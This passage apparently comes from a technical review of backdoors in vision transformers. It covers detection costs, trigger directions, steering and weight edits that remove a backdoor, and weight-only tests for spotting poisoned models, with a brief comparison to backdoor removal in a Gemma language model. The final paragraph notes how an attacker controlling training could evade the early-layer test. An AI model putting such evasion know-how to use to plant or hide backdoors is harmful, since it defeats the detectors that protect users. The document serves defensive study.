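BackdoorIDS runs its masked copies through the encoder in parallel. It took 0.03 seconds per image on BadEncoder, 0.20 on BadCLIP's vision transformer and 3.2 on BadVision. LLaVA took 9.9 seconds to produce an answer, so the 3.2-second check added about a third. Most of the 9.9 seconds presumably went to the language model, which doesn't have to process the masked copies. PatchDrop and PatchShuffle took 0.88 seconds on BadCLIP's vision transformer. Checking every image with either method would greatly increase the computation for an image classifier that answers in milliseconds.

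A defender could save computation by masking only the images that DetectViT flags, but the second test must work on the same attack. On TrojViT, BackdoorIDS caught 5% of triggered images in the group's later tests, so it would discard nearly all of DetectViT's correct flags. The patch-processing tests caught 87.6% and wrongly flagged 21.4% of clean images. If their errors were independent of DetectViT's, requiring both to flag an image would catch about 80% of triggered images and wrongly flag 1.3% of clean ones. If 5% of images were triggered, 77% of the flags would then be correct, up from 45% for DetectViT alone. The real gain may be smaller, because both detectors could wrongly flag the same unusual clean photograph.

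## When trigger information reaches the class token, layer by layer

Masking can show that part of an image affects the output, but not at which layer the effect reaches the class token. Karayalçin and colleagues looked for that layer by comparing a model's internal state on the same image with and without the trigger. Their March 2026 study examines what the class token contains and doesn't use attention weights. The comparison requires the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have, so they present it as a way to study backdoors rather than a defence.

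### The trigger direction

Take $n$ clean images $x$ and add the trigger to each to get a matching image $x_t$. If $x^\ell$ and $x_t^\ell$ are the model's activations after layer $\ell$, the trigger direction is their average difference:

$$r^\ell = \frac1n \sum_{(x,\,x_t)} \big(x_t^\ell - x^\ell\big)$$

Averaging the changes across images cancels much of what is specific to each image and keeps what the trigger changes in all of them. For example, if the class token had only two numbers, and the trigger changed them by (2, 4) in one image and (4, 4) in another, the trigger direction would be the average, (3, 4).

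Karayalçin and colleagues computed two versions. One uses only the class token's vector, which has 768 numbers in the Base model. The other joins the vectors of all 197 tokens, so it records a separate change for each position in the image.

A difference between two sets of activations may have no effect on the model's prediction, so they tested the direction $r^\ell$ by steering. They added it to a clean image's activations at layer $\ell$, ran the remaining layers as usual, and checked whether the model predicted the target label. They also subtracted it from triggered images' activations and checked whether the model returned to the true label.

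They then removed the direction from the model's weights, a technique from research on how language models refuse requests:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W$$

Here $\hat r$ is the direction from one chosen layer, which must have length 1 for the formula to work. They applied the edit to the matrix that turns patches into tokens and to the output matrices of every attention step and feed-forward network. The reason for choosing these matrices is clear from the way Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write out what a layer does to a token's vector $h$:

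$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + W^{\ell}_{\text{attn}}\, z^{\ell}_{\text{attn}} + W^{\ell}_{\text{mlp}}\, z^{\ell}_{\text{mlp}}$$

The vectors $z$ are the intermediate results of the attention step and the feed-forward network. After the edit, $\hat r^\top W = 0$ for both matrices, so neither product can change the token's component along $\hat r$. Biases and position vectors can still add to that component, but they add the same amount for every image, so the component can't be used to distinguish triggered images from clean ones.

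For the toy direction (3, 4), which has length 5, $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). The matrix in this example is invented.

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| First row of $W$ | 2, 1 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| Second row of $W$ | 1, 3 | −0.6, 0.6 |
| Output for the input (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Output's component along (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 0 |
| Output's component along (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

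The edit removes the output's component along the trigger direction and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged.

### Steering and removal in 33 models

Karayalçin and colleagues downloaded ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet with 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images poisoned. The WaNet, SSBA and TrojanNN attacks were available for all three datasets. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models also covered BadNets, BPP and an attack that blends a picture into the image, and the CIFAR-100 models also included InputAware, which generates a different pattern for each image. BadNets and TrojanNN use a fixed pattern in one part of the image.

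Some attacks worked poorly, especially at 1% poisoning, so the averages below cover only the 33 of 48 models in which the attack originally succeeded at least 90% of the time.

| Intervention | Images given the target label | Triggered images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% of triggered images | 2.1% |
| Steering the class token only | 67.6% of clean images | 21.3% |
| Steering all tokens | 93.7% of clean images | 53.8% |
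| Removing the direction from the weights | 6.7% of triggered images | 64.7% |

Removal lowered accuracy on clean images only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The model may still have misclassified some triggered images simply because the trigger distorts them and makes them harder to recognise.

The 67.6% figure probably understates how well steering the class token alone can work. Karayalçin and colleagues steered at the layer where the combined success of adding and subtracting the direction rose most from the previous layer. Steering may work better at another layer, since the steepest rise may come before the peak if the effect builds up over two or three layers. They also didn't tune the steering strength.

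Subtracting the direction from the class token also leaves the trigger's effects in the patch tokens, and attention can copy them back to the class token in later layers. Steering all tokens avoids this problem, but success can be less informative. If a fixed trigger always occupies the same position, adding its average effect to every token in an early layer is much like adding the trigger to the image, so steering can work before the model has detected the trigger.

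Removal failed only on the blended trigger in CIFAR-100. In one of those models, the attack success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. Across the 13 CIFAR-100 models, it averaged 15.9% after removal, although every other attack fell below 5%. The blended models, at most three of the 13, must therefore have averaged at least 52%. A picture that looks different in every patch might need more than one direction, but this can't be the whole explanation, because removal worked on blended triggers in CIFAR-10.

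The averages exclude the three BadNets models on CIFAR-100 because their success rates were 39.5%, 78.7% and 85.8%. Removal also worked on these models, reducing their success rates to at most 0.3%.

### What else removal takes away

A low attack success rate after removal doesn't prove that the edit removed only the backdoor, because the model may no longer be able to predict the target label at all. The appendix reports recall, presumably for the target class. The values must cover a single class because they are all whole percentages on CIFAR-100, which has 100 test images per class, and all multiples of 2% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 50.

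In one TrojanNN model on CIFAR-100, removal cut recall on clean images of that class from 90% to zero. In a WaNet model, it fell from 75% to 14%. Clean accuracy barely reflects this loss because each class makes up only 1% of the test images. Recovering the true labels of triggered images doesn't rule out the problem either, since the true class may already have had the second-highest score.

The Tiny ImageNet models with 10% poisoning give better evidence of a separable trigger direction. Recall fell only from 92% to 88% for TrojanNN and from 94% to 90% for SSBA, while the attack success rate dropped below 1% for both. Recall fell more for WaNet, from 94% to 70%.

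This is probably because a successful trigger also makes the class token resemble that of a target-class image. The average difference then reflects the target class as well as the trigger, particularly in later layers. Karayalçin and colleagues similarly warn that steering by subtracting a late-layer direction might stop the model from ever predicting the target class.

Kim and colleagues found a comparable side effect in language models. In one of Google's Gemma models, removing only the backdoor direction left an attack success rate of 5.5% but increased harmful responses by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with the directions that make the model refuse harmful requests. Preserving those refusal directions limited the increase to 5.8 points. An equivalent edit for an image classifier would preserve the direction that identifies ordinary images of the target class.

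### Faint triggers usually arrive earlier

Steering at each layer gives an estimate of when trigger information reaches the class token. In early layers, adding the class-token direction has almost no effect on the model's prediction. Steering success then rises sharply over two or three layers. For SSBA, the rise began at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and layer 5 on the other datasets, and the curves looked similar at 5% and 10% poisoning.

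Karayalçin and colleagues found that trigger information reaches the class token in earlier layers for WaNet, SSBA and BPP, whose faint changes vary with the image, than for attacks that use fixed patterns. They tested WaNet and BadNets, a fixed-pattern attack, on a DeiT-Small model they had fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. Steering the class token started to work in the middle layers for WaNet but only in the last few for BadNets. They saw the same order in Swin-Small, using the average of its tokens in place of a class token.

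Another of their experiments lets us compare all six attacks on CIFAR-10. They started with triggered images and changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, following the gradient to push the model away from its current answer. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change in the class token and the trigger direction. A value of −1 means the change points exactly opposite to the trigger's average effect. The table gives the averages at 10% poisoning for images whose predictions returned to the true class.

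| Trigger | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | −0.73 | −0.81 | −0.83 | −0.82 | −0.78 | −0.71 |
| SSBA | −0.64 | −0.85 | −0.88 | −0.91 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| BPP | −0.56 | −0.75 | −0.87 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.89 |
| Blended | −0.21 | −0.47 | −0.64 | −0.94 | −0.96 | −0.94 |
| TrojanNN | −0.27 | −0.44 | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.81 | −0.83 |
| BadNets | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.16 | −0.40 | −0.85 | −0.92 |

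By layer 7, the pixel changes largely reverse the effect of the three faint, input-dependent triggers, but they don't do so for BadNets until layer 10. This is only indirect evidence of timing, because similarity can be large in magnitude for other reasons, especially in early layers. For SSBA, it was already −0.48 in layer 4 when the pixel changes started from a clean image, which has no trigger to reverse. Still, the order agrees with the steering results.

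The blended picture covers every patch, but its layer-by-layer results are closer to those of the fixed patterns than to WaNet's. So covering the whole image isn't enough to make trigger information reach the class token early. Varying the trigger with the image doesn't seem to be enough either. For InputAware, in the CIFAR-100 model with 5% poisoning, the similarity was −0.08 at layer 10 and fell to −0.78 at layer 11, a later drop than for any trigger in the table.

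Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model can detect from a single patch. WaNet, SSBA and BPP make slight changes to the image that the model can detect in each token separately. BPP's reduced colour levels, for example, give the same kind of cue in a patch of sky as in a patch of fur. A blended picture puts a different piece of the pattern in each patch, so the model needs different features to detect it at different positions. This explanation fits the table well, but the experiments don't test it directly.

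Attention maps from another kind of model are consistent with patch-trigger information reaching the class token late. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in models that control robots from camera images and instructions. In its heatmaps, attention looked much the same in the shallow layers with or without a localised trigger, and shifted to the trigger mainly in the deeper layers.

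### Arrival without an attention peak

If every patch can reveal the trigger separately, the information can reach the class token without any patch standing out in the attention. This is an inference from the explanation above, because Karayalçin and colleagues didn't measure attention. Let $s_i$ be the strength of the trigger signal in patch $i$'s value vector. Leaving aside the class token's attention to itself, one head passes on

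$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde a_i\, s_i$$

If every patch has the same signal $s$, then $g = s$ for any attention pattern, because the weights sum to one. If only patch $k$ has the signal, then $g = \tilde a_k s$. With 196 patches and evenly spread attention, the class token receives only 0.5% of that patch's signal. If the trigger patch has a score advantage of 5, as in the earlier example, the class token receives 43%. Unlike a trigger visible in every patch, a patch trigger therefore needs either a large attention weight or a very strong signal.

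Broad attention may make a faint trigger easier to detect. Suppose ordinary image content adds independent noise of the same size to each patch's signal. Attending evenly to 196 patches instead of one then divides the noise by $\sqrt{196} = 14$ and keeps the full signal. Training on such a trigger could therefore favour broad attention, which would be consistent with the unusually high entropy that Liu and colleagues saw with some blended triggers.

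This would also help explain why covering the most influential region did so little against WaNet. But a faint trigger can still change the attention weights, as Huang and colleagues found when they detected BadVision's whole-image trigger by comparing heads. The calculation shows only that such a change isn't necessary. Recording class-token attention around layers 5 to 7 in the public WaNet models would show whether the weights change there.

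### Looking for the shortcut in the weights

The finding that trigger information reaches the class token in early layers led to a test that examines a model without any images. The early layers of an ordinary classifier process simple features and are unlikely to push the class token directly towards one particular class. Karayalçin and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor might make them do so, and that this might be visible in those layers' output matrices.

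Let $c_i$ be the row of the classification head that computes the score for class $i$. Each entry of $c_i^\top W_\ell$ then measures how strongly one column of an output matrix in layer $\ell$ pushes towards that class. The test counts the entries whose absolute value exceeds a threshold $t$ in the first $n$ layers:

$$s_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \sum_j \mathbb{1}\!\left[\,\big|(c_i^\top W_\ell)_j\big| > t\,\right]$$

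It then compares the highest count with the second highest:

$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\sigma, t)}$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the counts for all classes except the top one. The test flags the model if $Z$ is above 3. If the two highest counts are 40 and 12 and $\sigma$ is 4, $Z$ is 7 and the top class is the suspected target. If the highest count were 20 instead, $Z$ would be 2, which is below the threshold.

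The test identified the target class easily for WaNet and BPP, over many choices of $n$ and $t$. Results for SSBA were borderline and depended more on those choices, and the test failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. Methods that look for attention peaks show roughly the reverse pattern, doing best on patch triggers and struggling with WaNet. The test likely failed on patch triggers because a trigger that reaches the class token only in the last few layers needn't leave any shortcut in the first few.

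A defender could use both approaches, running the weight test once on receiving a model, which takes about a minute, and an attention-based detector on the images that arrive later. But Karayalçin and colleagues do not report a false positive rate on clean models, and a defender would have to choose $n$ and $t$ without knowing the attack. The formula can also be too sensitive. If only one class has an entry above the threshold, then $Z = 1/t$, which exceeds 3 whenever $t$ is below one third.

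Weight tests don't have to miss patch triggers. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examine only the final layer, where a successful trigger must have arrived whatever its type. If the trigger shifts the final features from $f(x)$ to $f(x) + \delta$, the target class $t$ beats another class $j$ by

$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot f(x) + (w_t - w_j)\cdot\delta + (b_t - b_j)$$

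where $w$ and $b$ are the final layer's weights and biases. In a vision transformer, the average $\delta$ is essentially the class token's trigger direction at the end of the network. Training can increase the target's lead by aligning $w_t$ with $\delta$ or by raising the bias $b_t$, and either can make the target class stand out from the others. The method combines up to 62 measures of such irregularities.

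On Tiny ImageNet, the method identified 98.2% of 1,120 backdoored models, including some with patch triggers, and wrongly flagged six of 84 clean ones. These results combine ViT-B/16 with three convolutional networks, so the method's accuracy on vision transformers alone is unclear. Yu and colleagues needed 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to configure it, while the early-layer test needs no such models.

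Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls training could avoid the early-layer test fairly easily. For example, the attacker could penalise large values of $c_i^\top W_\ell$, which might push the shortcut into later layers that the test doesn't examine.
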